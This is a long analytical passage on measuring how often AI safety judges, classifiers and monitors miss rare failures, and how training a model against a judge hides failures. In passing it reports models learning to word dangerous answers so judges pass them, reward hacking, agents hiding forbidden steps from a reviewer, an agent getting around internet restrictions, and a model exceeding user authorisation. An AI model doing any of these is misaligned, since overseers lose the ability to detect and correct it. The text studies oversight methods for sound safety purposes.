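A grader that counts useless answers as harmful makes the classifiers look worse than they are, so this error doesn't undermine the results, but missing dangerous answers would. A dangerous answer that takes a different route from the five sample answers might match few of the listed phrases, and the test would count it as harmless. In the automated tests, a model also had to turn any disguised answer into plain English before grading, and an answer it failed to decode could look harmless too. Sharma and colleagues accept that the rubrics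 may have produced both kinds of error.

The human checks that the researchers report could find only answers that the automated grader had scored too high. The researchers read high-scoring answers and found that many gave too little context for anyone to act on. They also noticed that the grader marked some harmless answers as harmful, and they reduced this by splitting its work into two steps. They do not describe a similar check of answers that the grader had marked as failing, and they do not report how many answers people read or how often a person and the grader agreed. Cunningham and colleagues used the same grading method a year later and also do not report an agreement rate.

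Related models did most of this work. Claude models supplied the reference answers for the rubrics, and the bounty's organisers used Claude to grade the submissions. If Claude failed to identify a piece of information as dangerous, the rubric would probably omit it, the classifier's training data might not have included it, and the test would then record no failure.

### Whether the classifiers make fewer errors than people

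People wrote the constitution, attacked the system and read some of the results, but neither study compared how many harmful exchanges human experts and the classifiers missed in the same sample. The results therefore can't show whether the classifiers make more or fewer errors than people.

The published false alarm rates don't allow a fair comparison between classifiers and human labelers, because they were measured on different material. The 2026 system wrongly flags at most 0.05% of traffic, while Redwood's labelers may have wrongly flagged up to 0.2% of harmless snippets. But much of what people ask Claude has nothing to do with weapons, and a person would hardly ever flag a request for help with a spreadsheet. Redwood's snippets were all fiction in which somebody might have been hurt. A fairer test would use difficult material such as the graduate chemistry questions, on which the 2025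 classifiers had a false alarm rate of 26% and a chemist might do much better.

The classifiers can, however, check every exchange while Claude is still writing, which no team of people could do. Without such a filter, a developer would realistically have to rely on the chatbot's safety training alone, and adding the classifiers clearly improves on that.

The 0.05% figure is little help in estimating how often the classifier's flags are correct. At that rate, the system flags 500 of every million exchanges. If only one exchange in a million is harmful, at most one of those 500 flags (0.2%) can be correct. That maximum depends on how common harmful exchanges are, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of how common they are.

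| Harmful exchanges | Number in a million | Highest possible share of correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 100% |

Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. They don't report checking which flagged queries were harmless. If only one query in a million is harmful, the two rates are nearly equal. If one in ten thousand is, up to a fifth of the flags could be correct.

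A filter with low precision can still be useful. Even at 0.2%, a flagged exchange would be 2,000 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, and 499 unnecessary refusals may be acceptable if they come with stopping one serious attempt to make a weapon. But the flag rate can't show whether the classifier caught that attempt. The rate would still be 0.05% if the classifier had missed the one harmful exchange in a million and flagged another harmless one instead.

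## Whether a judge stays accurate when a model is trained against it

A judge's miss rate depends on the outputs it reads. Developers can estimate it on a model's current outputs, but training the model on the judge's verdicts changes those outputs. The failures that the judge catches become rarer while the ones it misses remain, so the old estimate is too low. This can happen even if the model learns nothing about the judge.

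### The failures that training leaves behind

Suppose a model produces 1,000 failures in every million outputs and a judge catches 950 of them, a miss rate of 5%. The developer penalises every output the judge flags, and training removes 99% of the failures that the judge can catch. Training does not reduce the other 50, because they are never penalised. The model now produces 9.5 failures per million that the judge catches and 50 that it misses.

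The failure rate measured by the judge has fallen a hundredfold, from 950 to 9.5 per million, but the true rate has fallen only about seventeenfold, from 1,000 to 59.5. The judge now catches 16% of failures, down from 95%, although it would still give any particular output the same verdict as before.

The gap widens as training removes more of the failures that the judge can catch.

| Catchable failures removed | Caught, per million | Missed, per million | Fall in measured rate | Fall in true rate | Miss rate |
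|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | none | none | 5% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 10-fold | 7-fold | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 100-fold | 17-fold | 84% |
| 99.9% | 0.95 | 50 | 1,000-fold | 20-fold | 98% |

If the judge initially misses a share m of failures, and training removes a share s of the failures the judge catches, its new miss rate is m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − s)). Training can't reduce the true failure rate by more than a factor of 1/m, which is 20 here, however long it continues.

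Correcting for the judge's miss rate doesn't help if the developer measured that rate before training. Dividing the 9.5 failures per million that the judge caught by its pre-training catch rate of 95% gives an estimate of 10 per million, about a sixth of the true number.

The example assumes that training has no effect on the failures the judge misses, which may be too pessimistic. A chatbot that learns not to state a dangerous dose plainly may also stop hinting at one. If training also removed half of the missed failures, 25 of them would remain, and the judge would catch 28% of all remaining failures. The miss rate stays at 5% only if training removes the same share of caught and missed failures, which seems unlikely when the judge and the model share a blind spot.

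The example also leaves out false alarms. Training discourages the harmless outputs that the judge flags, which lowers the measured rate further without preventing any failures.

### Models that learn to satisfy the judge

Training can also add to the failures that a judge misses. Suppose that in 5% of the 940 or so failures that training seemed to remove, the model still gives the dangerous answer but words it so that the judge passes it. The judge now misses 97 failures per million and catches only 9% of the total. It still flags 9.5 per million, so the change doesn't show up in its count.

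A model can learn to get dangerous answers past the judge without intending to. If it happens to phrase a few of them in a way that the judge passes, those answers aren't penalized, and training makes that phrasing more common.

Researchers call the general problem over-optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022 using reward models, which score outputs for use in training. They let one reward model stand in for human judgment, trained others on its labels, and then optimized a language model against those. The score the language model was optimized for kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. The selection effect in the table would only make the true failure rate level off. The fall in the stand-in's score means that further optimization was favouring worse outputs.

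Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much a panel of judges can overrate an output when a developer generates K candidates and keeps the one the panel scores highest. On average, the panel's score overstates the chosen output's quality by at most √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the panel's errors, plus any constant bias in its scores for that prompt. If the errors are typically about one point, the limit excluding any constant bias is about 2.1 points for 10 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000.

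The limit grows slowly, but it depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A judge that is usually accurate but is completely fooled by a few strange outputs would violate this assumption, and a long search would probably find those outputs. Afrin and Shihab also warn that their guarantees may not hold when the model keeps changing in response to the judge, as it does in training.

In one experiment, a small language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 school math problems, and a panel of five judges picked the one with the highest average score. At least one attempt was correct on about 37% of the problems, but the panel's pick was correct on only 10%. Single judges did 2.8 percentage points worse on average. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores was detectably better than a plain average.

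There is some evidence of the same tendency in large models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming. In that work, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Such a model will behave well where the grader rewards what the developer wants and fail where it doesn't, and the grader is least likely to flag those failures. However, the finding doesn't show how much a grader's miss rate rises during training.

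### An audit of safety judges under attack

Researchers who look for ways to make chatbots misbehave also use a judge to select outputs, but they keep the ones it flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four widely used safety judges in this setting. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark to four open models, using five standard methods that ranged from asking directly to automated searches for a prompt that works. They then compared the judges' verdicts with human labels for 6,642 of the answers.

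The labelers scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or higher as harmful. The scale measured whether the model complied with the request, not whether its answer would work. The researchers labeled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labelers for the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired labelers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

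For the main comparison, the researchers used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in the text and 53% in a chart caption.

Accuracy varied with three things that the tests changed:

- **The model.** On answers to direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for a small Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge in general.
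- **The method of attack.** For the small Llama model, another judge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the method. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.
- **The request.** The judges' average accuracy was 70% on the 41 requests they handled best.

These effects also interacted, so a developer can't measure each one separately and add them up. Direct requests were among the hardest cases to judge for the small Llama model but considerably easier for the Gemma model. Moving the judges' thresholds didn't help, because their scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

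However, the audit left out the easy cases, so these judges may do better than a coin flip across everything a chatbot writes. The researchers first ran a fifth judge over all the answers and had people label only those it flagged, because most of the others were refusals or irrelevant text. A judge that always agreed with the fifth judge would call every remaining answer harmful and score exactly 50% on the balanced set, even if it had been right about 99% of all the answers.

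The same choice left the fifth judge's misses unmeasured. If that judge passed a harmful answer, nobody labeled the answer, and the other four judges had no chance to catch it. The audit therefore gives much better evidence about false alarms than about misses.

The paper also swaps two percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts also fit the paper's statement that answers became less common as the harm score rose. Based on those counts, only about 22% of the answers that the fifth judge flagged were harmful.

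False alarms accumulated most when an attack generated many answers. One method tried each request up to 10,000 times, and researchers usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of its answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a model that gives 10,000 harmless answers will get about ten flags, and the researchers will almost certainly record a success. In one of the paper's comparisons, this method seemed the most successful, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision.

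People also didn't rate later answers from an automated search as more harmful than earlier ones. The researchers suggest that these attacks mainly stop a model from refusing and do little to make its answers more harmful.

One recommendation is to collect several flagged answers for each request before counting a success. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, at least one of five flags will be correct 71% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because answers to the same request are likely to mislead the judge in the same way.

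Safety training does the opposite and favours outputs that the judge passes, so misses should accumulate as false alarms did here. The audit has no data on this.

### Apologies and other surface features

A judge can be easy to exploit when it relies on features that usually accompany safe answers but don't make them safe. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a request, so an apology is a good sign that an answer is harmless. It stops being a good sign if a model learns to apologise and then answer the request anyway.

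Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether adding an apology to an answer would sway 11 language models used as judges. They took chatbot answers to safety-related prompts, made a copy of each with an apology at the start, and asked the judges which version was safer or whether the two were tied. The rest of the answer was identical, so the right verdict was always a tie.

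Most judges preferred the version with the apology. The share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost was 97 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and 83 for GPT-4o. Command R had the opposite bias, at −49. The larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected, but larger judges weren't reliably less biased in general.

The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. Changing which answer came first moved the result by up to 29 points. Making answers longer without changing their meaning had little effect, contrary to a common belief about model judges.

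These judges are now old, and they compared answers instead of labeling each one acceptable or unacceptable. A newer judge might not favor an answer just because it apologizes. The more lasting finding is that agreement with people didn't reliably predict which judges would resist such tricks. If 80% of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that looks only for apologies will often agree with people. A developer would discover the weakness only by testing harmful answers that contain apologies, and training against the judge could make those answers more common.

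Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries. Well-chosen juries agreed with people more often and were harder to mislead, but even the best were still sensitive to surface features.

### Keeping a judge or a test out of training

A developer can keep a second judge out of training and use it only to check the result. Suppose this judge also misses 5% of the original failures. If its misses are unrelated to the first judge's, it will catch about 57 of the 59.5 failures that remain after training, and its count will fall seventeenfold, as the true number did. If it shares 40 of the first judge's 50 misses, it will catch only about 19, and the failure rate will seem to have fallen nearly fiftyfold.

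The *Coin Flip* audit suggests that judges' errors are likely to overlap substantially. It checked how often each of four judges was right on answers that the other three all got wrong. Three of the four were right on 17% to 30% of these answers, compared with 51% to 59% overall. Some of the overlap may come from mistaken human labels.

A held-back test also becomes less informative each time a developer uses it to make a choice. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticises a system card that describes running the same tests on many snapshots of a model and using the results to guide training. If the developer continues until most of the tests pass, the released model is bound to pass most of them, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. For example, if a bad snapshot has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent bad snapshots will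 pass. Snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so the real figure would differ, but choosing the snapshot with the best result still favours lucky ones.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, some graded by a language model. The overall score was a geometric mean that fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so a method couldn't succeed by exploiting a single grader.

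The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents by having the operating system block access to the data, rather than relying on instructions. For all ten kinds of failure, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. Because it could then no longer serve as the final test, they tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations, and made no choices based on its results. The chosen methods improved behaviour there too, which is good evidence that training against automated tests can produce improvements that extend beyond those tests. But the failures were common enough for ordinary benchmarks to measure, and the result may not apply to failures that occur once in ten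 thousand outputs.

The researchers detected agents trying to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs, but they may have missed others. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation in the scoring would produce a better result. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve the code.

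OpenAI has also proposed rules for separating training from oversight. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company had paused training of its most capable models earlier that month after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

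According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. Monitors check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If graders also scored it, training could teach the model to omit those signs, leaving the monitors without that evidence. Google DeepMind's advice to consider withholding a model's internal activations from the training judge has the same purpose.

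*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, outlines guidelines that list tests of alignment separately from the graders used in training. The tests include offline evaluations and worst-case stress tests. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Thezvi calls the full list a good aspiration but doubts that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system.

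Testing after training can still find serious problems. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that same month because internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Those results don't show what share of the remaining failures the tests detected.

### Retraining the judge and labeling new outputs

Developers can also look for failures that the judge missed, label them and train the judge on them. In the running example, suppose the retrained judge again catches 95% of the 59.5 failures per million that remain. Another round of training the model that removes 99% of the caught failures would leave about 3.5 per million. In principle, each further round could reduce the true rate about seventeenfold, but it would also make the failures needed to retrain the judge about seventeen times harder to find.

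OpenAI took a similar approach with its tests. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during use inside the company in ways that existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It says that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, but doesn't say by how much.

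This approach works only for failures that somebody notices. People may notice when an agent breaks a user's instructions mid-task, but they may miss a slightly wrong dose in a medical answer. Retraining can also leave the underlying weakness in place. A judge retrained to disregard apologies may still score answers too highly when they include a safety warning, and the model could learn to exploit that in the next round of training.

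Outsiders may notice failures that a developer's own staff and judges overlook. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) described a six-week project in which Transluce researchers would examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted.

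The developer needs human labels on outputs from the trained model to measure the judge's new miss rate. Earlier labels don't measure it because training changed the mix of failures. The new sample also has to include outputs that the judge passes. A developer who labeled only flagged outputs would find some of the 9.5 visible failures per million but none of the 50 hidden ones, which are scattered among nearly a million acceptable outputs.

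## Whether a judge's miss rate on rare failures can be measured

Measuring a judge's miss rate requires a set of true failures. Researchers often report how often the judge and a person give the same verdict, which is easier to obtain. When failures are rare, this agreement rate can be high for a judge that misses almost all of them, even higher than for a judge that catches nearly all of them.

### Agreement and detection

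Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested language models on questions about South Korean fire-safety rules. GPT-4o graded each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the National Fire Agency's official reply. To check the grader, two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's own answers by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 88.3%. The table gives each combination of verdicts as a share of all answers.

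| | People: wrong | People: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: wrong | 27.1% | 10.8% | 37.9% |
| Grader: right | 0.9% | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| Total | 28.0% | 72.0% | 100% |

If a wrong answer counts as a failure, the grader's miss rate is 0.9 / 28.0, or 3.2%, and its false alarm rate is 10.8 / 72.0, or 15%. The agreement figure doesn't show that the grader erred on right answers at nearly five times the rate it did on wrong ones. In many of these false alarms, the official reply was short and the grader penalised an answer for giving more detail.

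The paper calls the 10.8% a "False Negative (FN) rate". It treats a right answer as the positive case, so its false negatives are what a safety team would call false alarms. The 10.8% is also a share of all answers, and the error rate among right answers is higher, at 15%.

Dividing missed failures by all outputs, instead of by all failures, distorts the miss rate much more when failures are rare. In the running example, a judge missed 10 of the 100 failures in a million outputs. Its miss rate is 10%, but the missed failures are only 0.001% of all outputs. A judge that passed everything, missing all 100 failures, would score only 0.01% on the same measure. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models, avoids this mistake by dividing missed cases by all actual cases of misbehaviour.

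Ranking judges by agreement can also put them in the wrong order, as it did in the grammar study. If only one answer in ten thousand were wrong, the fire-safety grader would catch 97% of the wrong answers but agree with people only 85% of the time. A grader that marked every answer as right would agree with people 99.99% of the time, even though it would catch no wrong answers.

Some researchers instead compare judges with each other. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, reports agreement mostly above 0.85 among four model graders and concludes that their assessments are generally reliable. But judges that miss the same failures would also agree. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that testing judges individually can't show how their errors are related.

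A judge that detects failures well under one policy may do worse under another. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by giving them new information and different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with their existing views. A developer who changes the definition of a failure therefore needs to measure the miss rate again.

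### How many failures a test needs

A judge that misses 1% of failures will catch n failures in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, if its misses are independent. This probability drops below 5% at n = 299. A developer who tests a judge on about 300 true failures and sees no miss can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is under 1%.

| Claim about the miss rate | Failures needed, with none missed | Random outputs needed, at one failure in 10,000 |
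|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 590,000 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |

The last column gives the number of outputs that would contain that many failures on average. One miss raises the number of failures needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628.

Somebody also has to find the failures. Redwood's estimate of $10,000 for 30,000 labels is about 33 cents per label, so labeling 3 million outputs once each would cost about $1 million. Redwood's labelers read four sentences at a time, and a long record of an AI agent's work would cost far more to label.

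The developer can save money by reading everything the judge flagged and only a sample of what it passed. In the running example, the judge flagged 10,089 outputs and passed 989,911, including 10 failures. With only about one failure per 100,000 passed outputs, human error becomes the main problem. A labeler who wrongly flags 0.2% of acceptable outputs would report about 200 false alarms for each real failure. If the developer took those reports as correct, it would estimate the judge's miss rate at about 96%, when the actual rate is 10%.

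A second labeler could review the 200 or so reports. On average, fewer than one false alarm would remain if the two labelers' mistakes were unrelated, but the same passages may well confuse both. The review also wouldn't recover failures that the first labeler overlooked. If people tend to overlook the same failures as the judge, the measured miss rate will be too low.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for labelers' mistakes when their error rates are known. Let P be the share of all outputs that the judge passes, and F the share that the judge passes and the labeler flags. If the labeler has miss rate h and false alarm rate f, the share of all outputs that are failures missed by the judge is

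(F − fP) / (1 − h − f).

The correction assumes that the labeler's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, both among real failures and among non-failures. Like Pinterest's correction, it also gives badly wrong estimates if the assumed false alarm rate is slightly off. If the labeler in the example misses 10% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 0.2%, but the developer assumes 0.21%, the formula gives about minus 100 missed failures per million outputs instead of the correct 10.

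Most teams check only the outputs that a judge flags as failures. Rohlfs and colleagues describe how MagicSchool, before it improved its judges, had a second model re-examine all 140,000 failures that the judges had reported in 2.5 million evaluations. The second model did not confirm 94% of them. This was useful evidence about false alarms, but any missed failures would have been among the other 2.36 million evaluations.

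### Planted failures

A developer can plant failures instead of searching for natural ones. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 language models as monitors of AI coding agents. An editing model altered real coding sessions to include failures such as a password written into a source file or a deletion that the user hadn't authorised. A filter removed sessions that no longer looked plausible, leaving 2,904. The monitors were told which kind of failure to look for, but not what the editing model had inserted or where, and they scored the failure's severity from 1 to 10.

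Apollo reports how closely the judges' scores matched a set of reference scores. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best single judge at ranking sessions by severity, with a correlation of 0.90. Apollo gives no miss rates because they depend on the score that triggers an alert, which Apollo left for the user to choose.

A judge can rank sessions well and still miss serious failures at a given threshold. In one session, an agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2. If scores of 7 or more triggered an alert, only GPT-5.5 of the three would have caught the failure.

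The reference scores came from several language models that knew what the editing model had inserted. Apollo refined this process until its researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they reviewed by hand. One error in 100 is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 5%, which is too high for testing a claim that a judge misses fewer than 1% of failures. Apollo also warns that the method is circular, since a judge does well by agreeing with the models that produced the reference. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other more closely than either did with the reference.

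Only 45 of the sessions contained failures of the highest severity, because catastrophic failures are hard to insert plausibly. Even if a judge caught all 45, the developer could be 95% confident only that its miss rate on such failures was below about 6.4%.

Planting failures solves the problem of finding them, but the measured miss rate applies only to failures like the planted ones. Suppose a judge misses 1% of obvious failures and 50% of subtle ones. If one in five natural failures is subtle, its true miss rate is 10.8%. A planted set in which only one in fifty is subtle would give an estimate of about 2%. A larger planted set with the same mix would reduce the random error but leave the estimate near 2%.

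Apollo's test placed failures in real sessions, which made it more realistic than a test built entirely from invented conversations. But the mix of failures depended on Apollo's choices, and a model can insert a failure on purpose only if it has some idea that the action is wrong. The test therefore probably underrepresents failures caused by a model's false beliefs, such as recommending an outdated medical dose.

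### Pools of severe cases

MagicSchool's judges caught all 570 failures the company invented to test them, but each of the 21 judges was tested on its own set of only 12 to 79 failures. Rohlfs and colleagues report that the 95% interval for the catch rate extends down to 73.5% for a judge tested on 12 cases and to 95.4% for the one tested on 79.

Combining the pools would give enough cases to support a claim that the miss rate is under 1%, but only for the 21 judges as a group and on cases like these. It would not show that any single judge, such as the one for student safety, had a miss rate that low.

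The cases were also easy by design, because reviewers removed the borderline ones. Some of the models that wrote the failures also served as judges. The team used the same cases to choose the judges' settings, and for the most critical judges it rejected any setting that missed even one failure. Rohlfs and colleagues say that their result does not estimate how many failures the judges catch in real use.

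MagicSchool's more lenient rubrics, and its rule that up to five runs must agree, could have raised the miss rate on subtle failures without affecting this test. If one run catches a subtle failure 80% of the time and the runs are independent, all five runs will catch it only 33% of the time. Every run would catch an unambiguous failure, so the pool wouldn't reveal the difference.

A pool like this is still useful as a regression test, which checks that a new version hasn't lost an ability the old one had. MagicSchool needed such tests because a supplier's update to one judge's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. An update could just as suddenly make a judge too lenient, and then the miss rate measured before it would no longer apply.

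### Failures that experts agreed on

A more natural test uses failures that a model produced without being told to. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) had physicians score models' diagnostic reasoning on 40 rare medical cases. Each case came in five versions, most of which omitted clues to the diagnosis. The researchers then tested four language models as judges on 142 failures, which the physicians had scored 0.25 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

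Each judge received the full case, the scoring rubric and the correct diagnosis. The researchers counted a failure as missed if the judge gave it a score of at least 0.75.

| Judge | Failures with a valid score | Passed by the judge | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |

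HuatuoGPT, which passed everything, was the only judge that specialised in medicine. It had also written some of the answers, and the researchers found that it favoured its own.

In one case, a model's reasoning mentioned signs of the correct diagnosis, a blockage at the stomach's outlet, but its final answer named a blockage in the small intestine. Automated judges, which had the correct answer for comparison, gave the response full marks for diagnosis, while the experts gave it zero. The judges may have given credit for the correct clues or for a confident explanation.

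All four judges are small by current standards, so newer ones may do much better. The 142 failures also came from only 40 cases, and one error about a case may lead a judge to pass several related failures. The 142 failures therefore provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated failures would.

This design depends on the experts being right. It also leaves out failures the experts missed or disagreed about, and disputed outputs can make up a large share of those finally labeled harmful. If a judge is more likely to miss a disputed failure than an obvious one, the test will understate its miss rate. The design is practical only when failures are common enough for experts to find by reading a few hundred outputs. The researchers made failures more common by removing clues from the cases, so the results may not apply to the rare mistakes a model makes when it has all the information.

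### Choosing what to read by the judge's score

A classifier gives every output a score, and an output just below the threshold is more likely to be a missed failure than one with a score near zero. A developer can therefore sample more heavily near the threshold and adjust for this by weighting each failure found. A failure that had a one in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 failures.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine this weighting with strata, groups that the developer samples separately. They prove that the combined method gives the right error rate on average, even when the scores are poor guides, if the selection probabilities meet certain conditions. One condition is that every output that could contain an error must have some chance of selection.

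In tests, the method often needed far fewer labels than random sampling. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, its average squared error was about one-ninth that of random sampling. On another set of digits, weighting alone did better than the combined method. The classifiers' error rates ranged from 0.44% to 19%, so even the lowest was 44 times a rate of one in ten thousand.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tried a simpler version on a classifier for paragraphs about wages. The researchers labeled 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. The typical spread in the recall estimate was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 under random sampling.

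These methods work less well when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed failures in the running example are among the 10,000 passed outputs with the highest scores, and the other 2 are scattered among the remaining 980,000. The developer reads all 10,000 high-scoring outputs and a random 10,000 of the rest. The random sample has about a 98% chance of containing neither of the other 2 failures, in which case the developer will estimate 8 misses. If it contains one of them, that failure will count as about 98 misses, and the estimate will be about 106.

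These estimates average 10, the true value, but a developer who runs the test once will usually get 8 and occasionally get a number ten times too high. With only two hidden failures, the usual error is small. If the judge had missed 200 failures with scores near zero, the developer would have about a 13% chance of finding none of them and in that case would still estimate 8.

This method is least likely to find the confident errors that language models share. A developer could use another judge's score to choose outputs, but this helps only if the second judge rates the failures that the first one missed as suspicious.

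*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting money laundering, avoids the problem because its labels are known in advance. It keeps every illicit transaction and samples only the legitimate ones, so a model's recall on the sample is the same as its recall on the full dataset. A developer can do this with a labeled archive of past failures, but not with new outputs whose failures nobody has found yet.

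### Sampling the same prompt many times

Some failures are rare because a model produces them only occasionally, even from the same prompt. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, running each prompt first five times and then 150 times. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, a judge labeled about 7.5% of responses unsafe both times, but the number of prompts with at least one such response rose from 771 to 1,554.

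The researchers also tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later, using their wording and their similarity to other prompts. The 10% of prompts they ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B.

Sampling a model's responses to the same prompt many times can give a developer more failures to test a judge on, and these are the model's own failures, not invented ones. If the model fails on 1 in 100 of those responses, labeling them will turn up failures 100 times as often as labeling outputs with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer still needs people to label the responses, because using the judge to find the failures would leave out the ones it misses.

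Broadwater and Broadwater used a judge to count failures and checked it against one researcher's labels for 200 responses. The judge caught 76.0% of the failures, and 81.1% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it missed 23 of 96 failures, which is consistent with a true miss rate from about 16% to 34%. A prompt that leads only to the kinds of failures this judge misses would look safe no matter how many times it was tried.

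False alarms are also a concern when each prompt gets 150 chances to trigger one. Of the 5,610 prompts on which Gemma had shown no failure in five attempts, 3.8% showed one in the longer test. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 4,000 at random could produce nearly that many. Random false alarms would not explain why the apparent failures tended to come from prompts similar to those that had failed before, though a judge that consistently misreads certain subjects could produce the same pattern.

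### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Statisticians have long tried to estimate the accuracy of medical tests when no perfect test exists. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for cases where several observers classify the same patients. The method starts with a guess about each patient's true condition, uses those guesses to estimate each observer's error rates, and then uses the error rates to improve the guesses. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

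In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply them to two groups in which the condition is not equally common. In each group, researchers can count how many people test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second or neither. Since the four shares add up to 100%, each group provides three independent numbers, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each test, and the prevalence in each group. Each test's error rates must be the same in both groups, and the two tests must err independently among people who have the condition and among people who don't.

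Suppose two judges never raise false alarms. Judge A flags 90 outputs, and judge B flags 80, including 72 that A also flagged. A therefore caught 72 of the 80 failures that B found, or 90%. This is a good estimate of A's catch rate on all failures, which would imply about 100 failures in total, only if the judges err independently.

Suppose there are another 50 failures that neither judge can recognise. Judge A has then caught 90 of 150, or 60%, but the three counts are the same, so the estimate is still 90%.

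When failures are rare, a tiny correlation between false alarms can also ruin the estimate. In a million outputs, two judges that each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable outputs will both flag about 100 of them by chance. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.01, they will both flag about 99 more, which is more than the 72 real failures that both judges caught in the example.

Language models don't meet the independence condition, and their shared errors can follow a pattern. In 51% of the mistakes that all nine judges in Kohli's panel made, they wrongly called two sentences contradictory, although only 16.5% of the reference labels were contradictions. A method that assumed independence would treat nine matching verdicts as almost certainly correct, even when all nine were wrong.

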